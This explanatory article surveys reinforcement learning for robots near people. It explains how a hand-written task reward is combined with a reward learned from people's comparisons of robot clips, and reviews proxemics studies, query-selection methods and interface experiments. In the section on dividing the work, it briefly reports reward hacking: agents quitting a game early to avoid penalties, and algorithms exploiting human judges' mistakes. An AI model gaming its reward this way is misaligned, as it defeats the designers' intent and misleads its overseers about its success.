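# Aligning human preferences with baseline objectives in reinforcement learning for robots near people

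## The two objectives of a robot that works near people

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result with a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise future scores. The method suits tasks with a clear measure of success, such as delivering parcels inside an office building, where a robot either reaches the right door without hitting anything or doesn't. But the people who share the corridors with the robot also care about how it gets to the door. They may dislike a robot that brushes past their elbow or comes at them fast, and nobody has a ready-made formula for that dislike.

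Aligning human preferences with baseline objectives means training one robot on two objectives. Engineers write the first, the task, as a score before training starts. An algorithm learns the second from people's judgements of how the robot behaves. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, and other groups work on it under different names.

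### How reinforcement learning works

The standard mathematical form of the setting is the Markov decision process. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as a list of six parts:

M = (S, A, P, R, d₀, γ)

S is the set of states the world can be in. For the delivery robot, a state might include its position and speed, the location of the door, and the positions of the people nearby. A is the set of actions, such as the speeds at which the robot can move forwards and sideways. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward function, which assigns a number to an action in a state. d₀ gives the probabilities of the different starting states, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state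 and action.

A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each situation. In current work it is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and puts out a movement command. When the robot follows its policy from start to finish, it collects a reward at every step, and the sum of those rewards is the return of the run:

return = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

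With γ = 1 this is a plain sum, and with a smaller γ later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 for reaching the door is worth about 6 at the start of the run if it comes after 50 steps, and less than 4 if it comes after 100. So discounting favours fast routes even if the engineers wrote no penalty for slowness.

The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the chance events in a run. R is its only information about what the engineers intended. If R contains no term for frightening people, the algorithm does not penalize policies for frightening them.

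### The baseline objective and what it leaves out

The baseline objective is the task goal that designers specify before collecting human preferences. Marta (2025) notes in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* that most robotic tasks have one, such as reaching a navigation waypoint. The baseline reward is the hand-written reward function that expresses this goal, and the baseline policy is the policy trained on that reward alone.

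A baseline reward can be very short. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) uses one for a simulated robot among 15 simulated pedestrians. The robot gets +10 for reaching its goal and −10 for a collision, and either event ends the run. At every other step, its only reward is the distance it moved closer to the goal. A computer can evaluate this function without supervision, which matters because one training run in the paper's experiments takes ten million steps and about two hours.

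The weakness of this reward function is that it deducts 10 points for touching a person but nothing for missing them by a centimetre. Any detour delays the reward for arriving, so the best policy passes as close to people as it can without too much risk of contact. The baseline policies did roughly that in the corridor version of the simulation. Their closest approach to a person, averaged over successful runs, was 0.16 m with one neural network design and 0.19 m with another. Those policies also collided with someone in 27% and 38% of runs.

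The gap also exists outside navigation. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that unsafe behaviour can persist even when a robot nominally succeeds at its task, and they do not treat success rates as evidence of safety.

### What people mind

Researchers call the wider problem social navigation. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its own navigation goals while adjusting its behaviour so that it does not worsen, and perhaps improves, the experience of those around it. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini et al., 2021) presents a similar idea as an optimisation problem, in which each agent picks the path that minimises the sum of a private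 cost, such as time to the goal, and a weighted social cost, such as intrusion into other people's space. Mavrogiannis and colleagues deliberately leave the social cost abstract because what belongs in it is still a research question. There are at least four candidates for inclusion, and the baseline reward above contains none of them.

**Distance.** Proxemics is the study of how people use the space between them. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who founded it in the 1960s, drew circular zones around a person: an intimate zone out to about 0.45 m, a personal zone out to about 1.2 m, and social and public zones beyond. Hall studied distances between people, so his zones may not hold for robots. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology tested this in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022). Thirty-two participants walked down a corridor 2.2 m wide while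 a humanoid robot drove past them, and after each of 36 passes they rated their comfort on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.12 at 50 cm and 6.65 at 110 cm. From 90 cm onwards, another 10 cm made no significant difference. These distances are from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person, so at 80 cm the gap between the two bodies was only about 36 cm.

The curve rises smoothly and has no threshold that marks an acceptable distance. The researchers suggest that a designer could pick a comfort level of 6, which corresponds to about 80 cm, but they admit that this choice is arbitrary. The order of the trials also affected the ratings. The same set of distances received an average rating of 5.64 when the robot came closer from one trial to the next, and 6.19 when it moved further away. This makes it harder to derive a fixed penalty from the ratings. The comfortable region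 is also not a circle. In an earlier experiment from the same university, *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, robots passed a person who stood still, and participants were less comfortable when the robot passed behind their back.

In *No Need for Speed?*, Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) drove a delivery robot at seven speeds towards people standing in a corridor. Average comfort fell from 5.48 out of seven at 1 mph (1.6 km/h) to 2.84 at 7 mph (11.3 km/h), and most of the fall came above 3 mph, which is close to walking pace. The sample was small, but the paper reports its size inconsistently, as 26 participants in the body and 11 in the abstract. A larger companion study with videos found a similar pattern in comfort. However, when viewers saw all the speeds side by side and chose a favourite, the most popular was 5 mph, although they had rated 2 mph as more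 comfortable. Apparently comfort is only part of what people want from a delivery robot, and some also want it to do its job quickly.

There is little evidence on which side people prefer a robot to pass them. The Eindhoven group expected traffic rules to make people prefer one side, but found no effect. However, their participants walked along a taped line, and the side was fixed before either the person or the robot moved. The group suspects that a robot that chose the "wrong" side in an open encounter would cause discomfort. Francis and colleagues treat the side as a convention. They see no inherent reason to prefer left or right, but say that a robot that follows the local habit avoids conflicts.

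**Predictability.** A person who can tell early where the robot is heading can plan around it. The museum guide robots of the late 1990s treated visitors as moving obstacles, which worked well enough for avoiding collisions. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe how such designs tend to go wrong. The robot fails to predict the person's movement and does something surprising, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two sidestep each other back and forth. A baseline reward penalizes the robot for the few steps of delay but does not account for the effect on the person.

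### Why designers divide the work

The obvious remedy is to write the missing terms by hand, and the results of Soualhi and colleagues give good reason to try it. They added a term based on Hall's zones, which penalises the robot for moving into people's personal space and rewards it for moving out again. In the corridor, the average closest approach rose from 0.16 m to 0.67 m with one network and from 0.19 m to 0.71 m with the other. Trips took 8% to 17% longer, but the success rate rose from 72% to 74% with the first network and from 60% to 80% with the second.

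Distance, though, is the easy case, because a program can measure it and there is a sixty-year-old theory to start from. The term still needs twelve hand-set numbers to describe the zones around one person, plus an overall weight. In further tests, too large a weight made the robot so cautious that its success rate fell. The zones are also circular, although personal space does not seem to be. The team kept the circles because a version that accounted for each pedestrian's walking direction trained less well. The pedestrians were simulated and no people judged the results; the team lists a study of human preferences as future work. The experiment shows that a robot can learn to keep its distance with a modest loss of performance, but not whether people would prefer that robot.

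Other parts of good manners are harder to write down, and their importance shifts with the situation. Francis and colleagues mention a hospital robot carrying an emergency drug, for which politeness matters less than arriving, and a robot in a narrow corridor, which may come closer to people than it should elsewhere. A designer would have to foresee each of these cases and assign it a number. Long reward functions also carry the risk of reward hacking, in which the learning algorithm finds behaviour that scores well under the written function but defeats its purpose. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

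At the other extreme, designers could drop the baseline reward and learn the entire objective from human answers. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback as Kaufmann and colleagues define it, and it has had great success with language models. For a robot, the main obstacle is the number of answers needed. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the usual number of human labels "prohibitively large", and Marta adds that constant questions burden people and can spoil their interaction with the robot. Many answers would also be wasted on teaching the robot to reach the door and not hit the wall, which a few lines of code already express. Human judges also make mistakes, and a learning algorithm can exploit those mistakes just as it exploits errors in a formula.

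Engineers write the baseline reward for the part of the job that a program can check. People supply the rest, usually by watching two short recordings of the robot and choosing the better one. An algorithm turns their choices into a preference reward, a reward function learned from judgements of robot behaviour. Keeping the two rewards separate also helps when they conflict. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that a person may prefer an action that the best policy for the task would not take. Marta goes further and argues that a single-valued reward cannot capture most human goals. If that is right, somebody has to decide how much of one objective to give up for the other, and separate rewards at least make that decision visible.

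### An invented example: four ways past a person in a corridor

A delivery robot has to reach a door, and a person is standing in the corridor that leads to it. The robot has four possible routes. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Route | What the robot does | Task return | Preference return | Duration (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes the person at 0.4 m | 10 | 0 | 8 |
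| B | Passes the person at 0.9 m | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| C | Takes another corridor | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| D | Slows down, then passes at 1.0 m | 7 | 2.2 | 16 |

The task return and the preference return are the undiscounted sums of the baseline rewards and the preference rewards, respectively, over the whole run. Their scales are arbitrary, so a point of task return has no fixed equivalent in preference return.

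People in this example judge the robot from five-step clips of its behaviour. On each route, all the preference reward falls within a single clip, however long the route is. Route A goes through Hall's intimate zone and has the highest task return. Route C avoids the person and has the highest preference return, but takes more than twice as long.

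## Training for the task first and asking people afterwards

An engineer with a baseline reward and a group of human judges has to decide when to use each. The delivery robot could learn the task and good behavior around people at the same time, or it could learn to reach the door before anyone judges how it gets there. Marta and colleagues teach the task first in their 2023 paper, which covers every step from a hand-written reward to a robot that has learned from real people's answers.

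### The procedure

1. Engineers write the baseline reward, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on it until the policy is as good at the task as training can make it. In the corridor example, this policy takes route A, which has the highest task return.
2. The robot runs the policy many times, and a program picks pairs of trajectories from the recordings. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run or in part of one.
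3. People watch each pair and choose the trajectory they prefer.
4. A learning algorithm fits a reward estimator to the choices. The estimator is a function that should give a higher total to the trajectory people chose, and its output is the preference reward.
5. The algorithm trains new policies for both objectives. It aims for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other.

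All four corridor routes, A to D, meet the condition in step 5. Compared with A, route B's task return is one point lower and its preference return two points higher. For D, the differences are three points lower and 2.2 higher, and for C, four lower and three higher. No route beats another on both returns, so the designers still have to choose among the four.

*Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, describes the outcome as a smooth interpolation between the learned preferences and the baseline objectives. According to the paper, a social force model guides the robot to its goal among pedestrians, and the learned part of the system adjusts that model. Social force models, which are commonly used to simulate crowds, treat each walker as pulled toward a goal and pushed away from other people. If the baseline robot already moved under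 such forces, it probably gave way to people somewhat before anyone judged it, and people's answers then adjusted how much.

In the user study, real people made the choices that the team used to train a policy for a simulated social setting. The paper's abstract describes the method as sample-efficient, meaning that few answers are enough, but it doesn't give the number of participants or queries, name a competing method, or report passing distances or collision rates. The abstract is therefore evidence that people's answers can steer a robot trained on the task first, but it doesn't show how much the robot improved or how many fewer answers this order required.

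### One reward or several

Most current methods learn a single reward from human feedback, but step 5 keeps two rewards separate until the end. This fits Marta's view that one number cannot capture most human goals.

This goes against a standard assumption of the field, the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising one expected sum of rewards. Suppose people give a single overall verdict on each pair of corridor routes. Someone waiting for a parcel will tend to favour A, and someone standing in the corridor may favour C. An estimator fitted to both sets of answers will produce a compromise, perhaps B, but nobody can tell from it how much was due to impatience and how much to discomfort. If the building later becomes a hospital and deliveries become urgent, the engineers have to ask everyone again. With two separate rewards, they can instead change the balance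 and retrain.

A defender of the reward hypothesis can correctly reply that choosing a balance combines the two rewards into one, and every robot does act on some balance. However, designers rarely know the right balance before they have seen the trade-offs between the options, and it varies from building to building. The case for several objectives is therefore stronger as practical advice than as a claim about what a single reward can express.

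People's preferences also partly overlap with the baseline objective. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) let people explain their choices in writing after watching a robot in a corridor with people walking around. A language model then sorted the explanations into distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed. Distance to the goal is also the baseline objective. People watching a robot still care whether it makes progress, so a preference reward learned from their choices may reward the robot twice for the same progress.

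### Why a trained robot makes better questions

Training on the task first reduces this double counting. If both clips in a pair show a robot heading competently for the door, progress is about the same in both, so the judge chooses mostly on how the robot moves. If one clip instead shows a robot stuck against a wall, the judge chooses on progress, even if the researchers hoped to learn about manner.

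Asking people about an untrained robot also wastes questions, because the robot moves more or less at random and seldom comes near anyone. If it comes close to the person in one clip out of 50, only one random pair in 2,500 shows two such encounters, and nearly all the others compare one kind of aimless movement with another. If the trained robot passes the person in half of its clips, one pair in four compares two ways of passing.

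Marta and colleagues describe this as narrowing the policy space, the set of all policies the robot could learn. Under most of those policies, the robot stands still, drives in circles or hits things. The baseline reward rules these out before people are asked any questions, so they can focus on the decisions where their attention matters most.

Human answers also take far longer to collect than simulated training steps. Soualhi and colleagues' simulated robot completed ten million training steps in about two hours, in which a person could answer 720 questions at ten seconds each.

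### Behaviour that never appears in the clips

The argument so far assumes that the trained robot's clips include behaviour worth choosing, but the corridor example shows that this can be false. A policy trained to the optimum takes route A every time, so every clip of an encounter shows the robot passing the person at 0.4 m. People can't vote for a pass at 0.9 m or for the other corridor, because no clip shows either.

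In practice the clips would vary a little, because many learning algorithms keep some randomness in the policy. Suppose the passes range from 0.35 m to 0.45 m. People choose the wider ones, and the estimator learns that more distance is better. If that pattern extends beyond the data, it pushes the robot towards route B, which is the right direction. But the answers don't show where extra distance stops helping, so an estimator fitted only to passes at around 0.4 m could keep rewarding distance well past the 0.9 m or so at which comfort levelled off in the Eindhoven experiment. Small variations on a pass also don't lead into a different corridor, so the clips still wouldn't show route C.

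More training on the task makes the clips more sensible but also more alike. How much this affected the 2023 system depends on whether the team took all its pairs from the baseline policy or went back to people with clips from later policies. This is unclear from the abstract.

One remedy is to ask people in rounds. Holk and colleagues describe current methods as continually refining the reward while people judge successive versions of the policy. They add that involving people step by step makes methods more robust and less likely to run into contradictory answers. In the corridor, the first round might move the robot from 0.4 m to 0.5 m, and the next set of clips would then vary around 0.5 m. After enough rounds the robot would pass at 0.9 m, people would stop favouring the wider pass, and the estimator would have data on where to level off. However, people must be available throughout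 training, and route C would still appear only if the robot happened to try it.

Engineers can also build the variety in before they ask anyone. Naver Labs Europe's *Fast adaptation of reinforcement learned robot navigation skills to human preferences* uses a navigation policy that takes a list of parameters as an extra input, so one network can drive in many styles. It then models which settings people prefer. *Promptable Behaviors* (2024) similarly trains one policy that accepts a weight for each of several objectives, then infers a user's weights from their preferences, so the robot adapts without further training. Either design could show routes A and B side by side on the screen. But engineers have to choose the parameters or objectives in advance, so they still do by hand some of the work that human answers were supposed to replace. If they didn't include a setting for approaching from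 behind, people can't adjust that behavior.

Demonstrations are a third source of variety. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* argues that they can supply a diversity of behaviour that pairwise questions lack. Someone can demonstrate route C by steering the robot into the other corridor, without waiting for the robot to discover it. However, the driver is usually not the person who meets the robot in the corridor, so the recording captures the driver's idea of good manners rather than that person's.

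### Moving gradually from one reward to the other

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, also train for the task first, but their examples of preferred behaviour come from outside the trained policy. Their method, ALIGN-GAP, is for agents that play computer games. It starts with an agent that already scores well and ten recorded episodes of play in the desired style. A reward model then learns to rate stretches of the recordings above stretches of the agent's own play. The method always treats the recorded play as better, so nobody has to compare clips.

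ALIGN-GAP changes the learned reward in two ways before using it. The first is calibration: for every situation the agent meets, the method subtracts the score that the original agent's action would have received. Behaviour that the agent had already mastered then earns about zero, and the reward concentrates on what it has yet to learn. The second is a gradual handover:

R(t) = (1 − α(t)) · r_env + α(t) · R_cal

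Here r_env is the game's own reward, R_cal is the calibrated reward, and α(t) rises from 0 to 1 during training. The agent trains for five million steps on the game's reward alone and then for one million steps on this mixture.

The experiments give good reason not to switch abruptly. In one, a simulated running animal had to match a style that puts ten times the usual weight on moving forward. Agents in the target style scored about 105 on the environment's own reward. When Liu and colleagues switched the trained agent straight to the learned reward, without calibration, its score fell from 103 to about zero. With ALIGN-GAP, it ended at about 104. The handover seems to matter more than the calibration. Liu and colleagues ranked nine agents on 12 such tasks, with 1 the closest match to the target style. The full method's average rank was 1.25, compared with 2.9 without calibration and 5.4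 without the handover.

The paper's appendix gives a mathematical reason. It measures the distance between two reward functions by how weakly they correlate, after removing differences that do not affect which policy is best. With both rewards scaled to the same variance, the distance from the game's reward to the mixture is at most √α times the distance from the game's reward to the learned one. As α rises evenly from 0 to 1, √α averages 2/3, so for much of the handover the agent works on an objective fairly close to one it has already trained on. The proof requires that the two rewards are not negatively correlated, but they may well be in a narrow corridor, where keeping farther from a person takes more time.

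ALIGN-GAP aligned agents better than the competing methods on 17 of 21 tasks, but none of these tasks involves a robot near people. Twelve are locomotion tasks with simulated bodies, in which programs trained on altered versions of the environment's reward stand in for humans. The other nine come from three Atari games and use examples from a public replay dataset that an algorithm sorted into styles.

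The figure of 17 also matches the number of tasks on which ALIGN-GAP's game score came closest to the score of the play it was meant to imitate. This is a weak test of style, since two players can reach the same score in very different ways, and Liu and colleagues caution against reading it as one. The ranking by target style is a more direct test, and ALIGN-GAP comes first on 10 of the 12 locomotion tasks. The paper reports a correlation of 0.87 between these rankings and human evaluations.

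The same paper comes close to testing the order of training directly. Liu and colleagues trained rival agents from scratch on the learned reward, using a mixture of recorded and new play. After one million steps, ALIGN-GAP was closer to the target score on all 12 locomotion tasks. When the rivals received six million steps, the same total as ALIGN-GAP including its earlier training, it was still closer on 10 of the 12. So the earlier training helped more than the extra steps did. But the rivals never received the game's own reward, so the comparison only supports including task training. It doesn't show how an agent would do if it learned from both rewards from the beginning.

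For a robot among people, the end of the handover is a bigger problem than the start. Leaving calibration aside, if we apply the formula to the corridor returns, route A has the highest total until α reaches 1/3, route B from there to 3/4, and route C after that. Route D never has the highest total. A full run of the schedule therefore ends with the robot taking route C, the long way round, even if everyone in the building would have been happy with B. At α = 1, the total also no longer includes the penalty for collisions or the reward for reaching the door.

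This can work for game-playing agents because the recorded episodes show complete play, including the skills that keep a runner upright. Five-step clips judged for politeness don't show a robot how to find the door. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining a robot's existing reward model on a small set of new preferences can also leave the robot unable to do its original task. A designer could still use the gradual handover to introduce the preference reward, but would have to stop it before the baseline reward runs out.

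## Asking people which behaviour they prefer

In a comparison query, a person watches two clips of the robot and says which is better. Each answer gives little information, at most one bit according to Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*. Answers can also be slow to collect. In the PREDILECT user study, Holk and colleagues needed about 25 minutes of each person's time for 20 queries, a tutorial and a survey. Most research on queries therefore tries to get more information from each one.

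### The clips and the permitted answers

The two clips should differ in how the robot behaves and in as little else as possible. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, a study of a wheeled robot driving past a standing person, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) started and ended both clips at the same points in the same scene. They trained four policies with an extra term that pushed them to behave differently, then had two of the four drive each scene. Policies trained this way are also less likely to all take route A, which a single fully trained baseline policy would take. The team discarded runs with collisions or self-crossing paths so that participants would not be asked to judge a crash.

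Clip length is a compromise. A clip of a whole run shows the viewer the outcome, but a single answer has to cover everything the robot did on the way. A short clip isolates one piece of behaviour but may cut out the reason for it. For example, a five-step clip from route C shows the delivery robot turning into another corridor, and the viewer can't tell whether it is being considerate or is lost. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues mostly used clips of just three moves on a grid in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

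Research groups also handle ties differently. Participants in PREDILECT could answer "none" if they had no preference, and did so 13.75% of the time. Researchers usually store such an answer as half a vote for each clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered "can't tell" but dropped those answers from the data, and de Heuvel and colleagues made people choose.

Bıyık and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for the chance that someone picks one option over another, to allow the answer "about equal". They add a number δ for the smallest difference a person can notice. At δ = 1, the value in their experiments, someone answers "about equal" 46% of the time when comparing routes B and D (preference returns 2 and 2.2), and 10% of the time when comparing routes A and C (0 and 3). In their simulations, allowing this answer reduced the number of wrong answers. The option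 should be particularly useful for passing distance, where comfort levels off at some point. A few ties between 0.9 m and 1.1 m locate that point directly, whereas finding it with forced choices takes many answers that split nearly 50–50.

### Choosing the question that teaches the most

The simplest way to choose pairs is at random, as PREDILECT does. In active query selection, a program uses the answers so far to choose the most informative pair to ask about next.

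Bıyık and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that designers list in advance, such as speed or distance to other vehicles. Only the weights, written ω, are unknown. The program keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer.

The question whose answer is hardest to predict can reveal nothing about what a person prefers. An established method called volume removal looks for roughly this kind of question, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by the method's own measure, one of the best possible questions is a pair of identical clips. Nobody can predict which clip a person will pick, because the two are the same. A milder case is a car learning how fast its passenger wants to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. A program that simply halves the range would ask the passenger to choose between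 roughly 24.9 and 25.1 mph, which no passenger can tell apart.

Their alternative is to choose the pair with the highest information gain:

gain(Q) = H(q | Q, b) − E_ω[ H(q | ω, Q) ]

Here Q is the pair of clips, q is the person's answer, and E_ω is the average over the weights that the program still treats as possible. H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is under the current belief. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the person's weights were known exactly, which is how undecided the person is. A question scores well if its answer is hard to predict but easy for the person to give.

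Suppose the delivery robot is learning what one person in the corridor prefers, and the program has narrowed this to two equally likely possibilities. The person minds either the robot's speed or having to wait for it to leave. The probabilities below are invented.

| Pair of clips | Chance of choosing the second clip, if the person minds speed | The same, if the person minds waiting | First term (bits) | Second term (bits) | Gain (bits) |
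|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at 0.40 m and 0.41 m | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Routes A and B | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Routes A and D | 90% | 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Routes B and D | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Volume removal gives the first and last pairs the same score, because for each pair the two possible answers are equally likely in advance. Information gain gives them different scores. It also gives a score of zero to A against B, since almost anyone would choose B.

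If the person picks D over B, the probability that they mind speed rises from 50% to 90%. Asking about another pair of the same kind would then gain only 0.21 bits. Bıyık and colleagues base a stopping rule on this decline. They set a minimum gain for each question, and the robot stops when no available question would exceed its minimum. With a minimum of 0.3 bits, the robot would ask this person only one question.

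The method did well with real people. Fifteen participants judged a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and twelve judged a physical robot arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions. But the study compared information gain with volume removal, which is known to tend to choose near-identical clips, so it doesn't show how much information gain improves on a random draw of clearly different clips.

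Starting with a demonstration can reduce the number of questions needed more than choosing the questions cleverly does. In simulations by the same team, one demonstration followed by 10 queries worked as well as 20 to 35 queries alone, depending on the task. The team also proved that, under their model of the demonstrator, collecting demonstrations before queries yields at least as much information as the reverse order. More demonstrations don't always help. On the simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three worked less well than one.

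### Variety without a list of features

All of these methods rely on a short list of features. A preference reward is often a neural network with thousands of parameters, too many to maintain a practical probability distribution over. *VARIQuery* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for informative pairs using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each sequence of states into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the sequence from it. Accurate reconstruction requires the code to keep what distinguishes one clip from another, so similar clips tend to get similar codes.

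Holk (2025), in *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the next step as picking strategically from different clusters of codes. In the corridor, close passes, wide passes and detours might each form a cluster, so a query drawn across clusters would compare two kinds of behaviour. The method combines this variety with the reward model's estimates, because choosing for variety alone would keep repeating comparisons that earlier answers have settled, such as A against B.

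The codes come from the robot's movements, though, not from people's opinions of them. Two clips may get very different codes because the robot starts at opposite ends of the building, which people don't care about, while a 20 cm difference in clearance barely changes the code. *CLARIFY* builds people's preferences into the codes so that clips lie far apart when people clearly prefer one. This helps it find pairs that people can label without hesitation. *SENIOR* (2025) also selects pairs that are easy to compare.

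A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better robot. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that queries chosen to improve the reward model overall may fail to improve performance. *Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to old clips showing behaviour that the current policy would rarely produce. If the delivery robot stopped driving in circles long ago, an answer about circles improves the reward model only for behaviour the robot no longer shows.

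The remedy is to ask about what the robot does now, but this can make the questions less varied, since a well-trained policy's clips look alike. *DUO* favours clips relevant to the current policy and pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, then tries to keep the selection varied by using clustering to filter out near-duplicates.

### Asking for more than a choice

A choice between two clips doesn't reveal the reason for it. Suppose a person picks route D over route B because the robot kept a full metre away, even though they found the slowing down tiresome. An algorithm that learns only from the choice can't determine whether the person preferred D for the distance or the slowness. Enough varied pairs would separate the two, but Holk and colleagues cite experiments in which a reward model relied on irrelevant features even after thousands of comparisons.

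*POLITE* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people choose between trajectories and also label the good and bad parts with marks called highlights. The person in the corridor could mark the wide pass as good and the slow approach as bad. The reward model learns from the highlights as a second task, alongside predicting the choices. Marking takes extra effort, and if marking a clip takes as long as another comparison, the highlights have to improve the reward model more than one extra answer would.

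PREDILECT gets its highlights from the reasons people can type into a text box after each choice. GPT-4 receives the reason and a one-sentence description of the robot's job. For each feature the person mentioned (distance to the goal, distance to the human or speed), it returns whether the robot did well and whether the value was high or low. A program then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest and marks it as good or bad. Training raises the predicted reward on good stretches and lowers it on bad ones.

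Holk and colleagues tested this with workers from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 with the text box and 20 without. The workers watched a simulated robot drive among three people. They were told to imagine being those people and to judge both their own comfort and how well the robot reached its goal. Each group gave 400 answers about clips from the same pre-trained policy. When workers with the text box had a preference, they wrote a reason 61.44% of the time, or roughly 210 reasons in total.

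The policy trained with the reasons settled at a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 without them. In another run, the team used only the reasons about safety. That robot maintained a stronger repulsion from people throughout training, while the comparison robot's repulsion declined. Designers can therefore decide afterwards which kinds of reason should count, which they can't do when people give only a choice. The study doesn't report whether people liked the finished robots better.

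Two simulated tasks, with a program in place of the human, gave a similar result. Learning was faster with 200 queries answered with both choices and reasons than with 400 answered with choices alone. Reasons alone were much less effective than the two together. On a task with a running animal, the final score was 2,378 after 200 queries with both, compared with 635 after 200 queries with reasons alone and 968 after 400. The test favoured the method, because the program gave forward speed as its reason and that task mostly rewards forward speed.

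GPT-4 interpreted people's reasons fairly accurately. Compared with a human labeller, it identified the features with 86% accuracy, the sentiment with 77% and the high or low value with 80%. When it misses a feature, the system uses only the person's choice. A false positive is worse, because the reward model then learns from a reason nobody gave. The false-positive rate for features was 11.5%. Speed caused the most trouble. In one published example, GPT-4 coded praise for a slower pace as "low speed, good", and in another as "high speed, bad". Both discourage speed, but the first makes the program reward the slowest stretch of the clip, while the second makes it penalise the fastest.

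The list of features also limits which reasons can be used. If a worker writes that the robot came up from behind, none of the three features fits, and the reason is lost. Free text lets people raise things the designers didn't foresee, but the designers still have to notice these comments and add features for them.

### In a headset or on a screen

Most studies show people videos, which may not convey what it is like to have a robot drive past. De Heuvel and colleagues compared watching the same clips in a virtual-reality headset from the simulated person's viewpoint, on a flat screen from that same viewpoint, and on a flat screen from above.

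Thirty-one people, with an average age of 24.6, judged the same 25 pairs of clips in all three interfaces, in random order, giving 2,325 answers. They had to pick one clip from each pair, couldn't replay the clips, and filled in a questionnaire after each interface.

Participants rated the headset higher than both screen interfaces for confidence in their judgements and for immersion, and higher than the first-person video for ease of expressing a preference and for spatial understanding. About 81% ranked it first for usefulness and 91% for intention to use. Participants did not rate any interface as easier to use than the others.

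Participants often gave a different answer when they saw the same pair through a different interface. Their answers matched in 69.2% of cases between the headset and the view from above, 68.6% between the headset and the first-person video, and 67.0% between the two videos. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface and that a dataset should use only one.

The advice is sound, but the percentages are weak evidence that the interface caused the disagreement. Nobody judged the same pair twice in the same interface, so we don't know how often people would contradict themselves anyway. If each person had a fixed preference for every pair and gave the opposite answer 20% of the time, two rounds would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases even if the interface had no effect. That error rate is plausible when people must choose even between clips they find equal.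 It would also explain why people's answers for the two videos agreed with each other no more often than either agreed with their answers for the headset.

When people switched answers between the screens and the headset, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths on the screens and, in the headset, wider curves that left more room around the person. Random mistakes wouldn't favour one kind of path in each setting. The team ran no significance tests on this pattern because it hadn't controlled how the clips in a pair differed.

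They also trained one reward model per interface and used each to train a policy, weighting the preference reward 0.2 and the task reward 0.8. The averages below are over 1,000 runs per policy and include the baseline policy for comparison.

| | Headset | Screen, from above | Screen, first person | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
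| Time to goal | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Runs with a collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The robot trained on answers from the headset stayed 8 cm further from the person than the baseline did, and the one trained on answers from the overhead view came 5 cm closer. This fits the pattern in the disagreements, since a detour looks like wasted distance from above. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs, so some of them may be due to chance. The baseline already kept well clear of people, which left little room for improvement. A better test would use a policy that passes at 0.4 m and a person who is walking.

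### Changing the question to suit the algorithm

A learning algorithm also has to assume something about how people choose between clips. The common assumption is that they tend to pick the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Another is that they judge by regret, which is how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best available ones.

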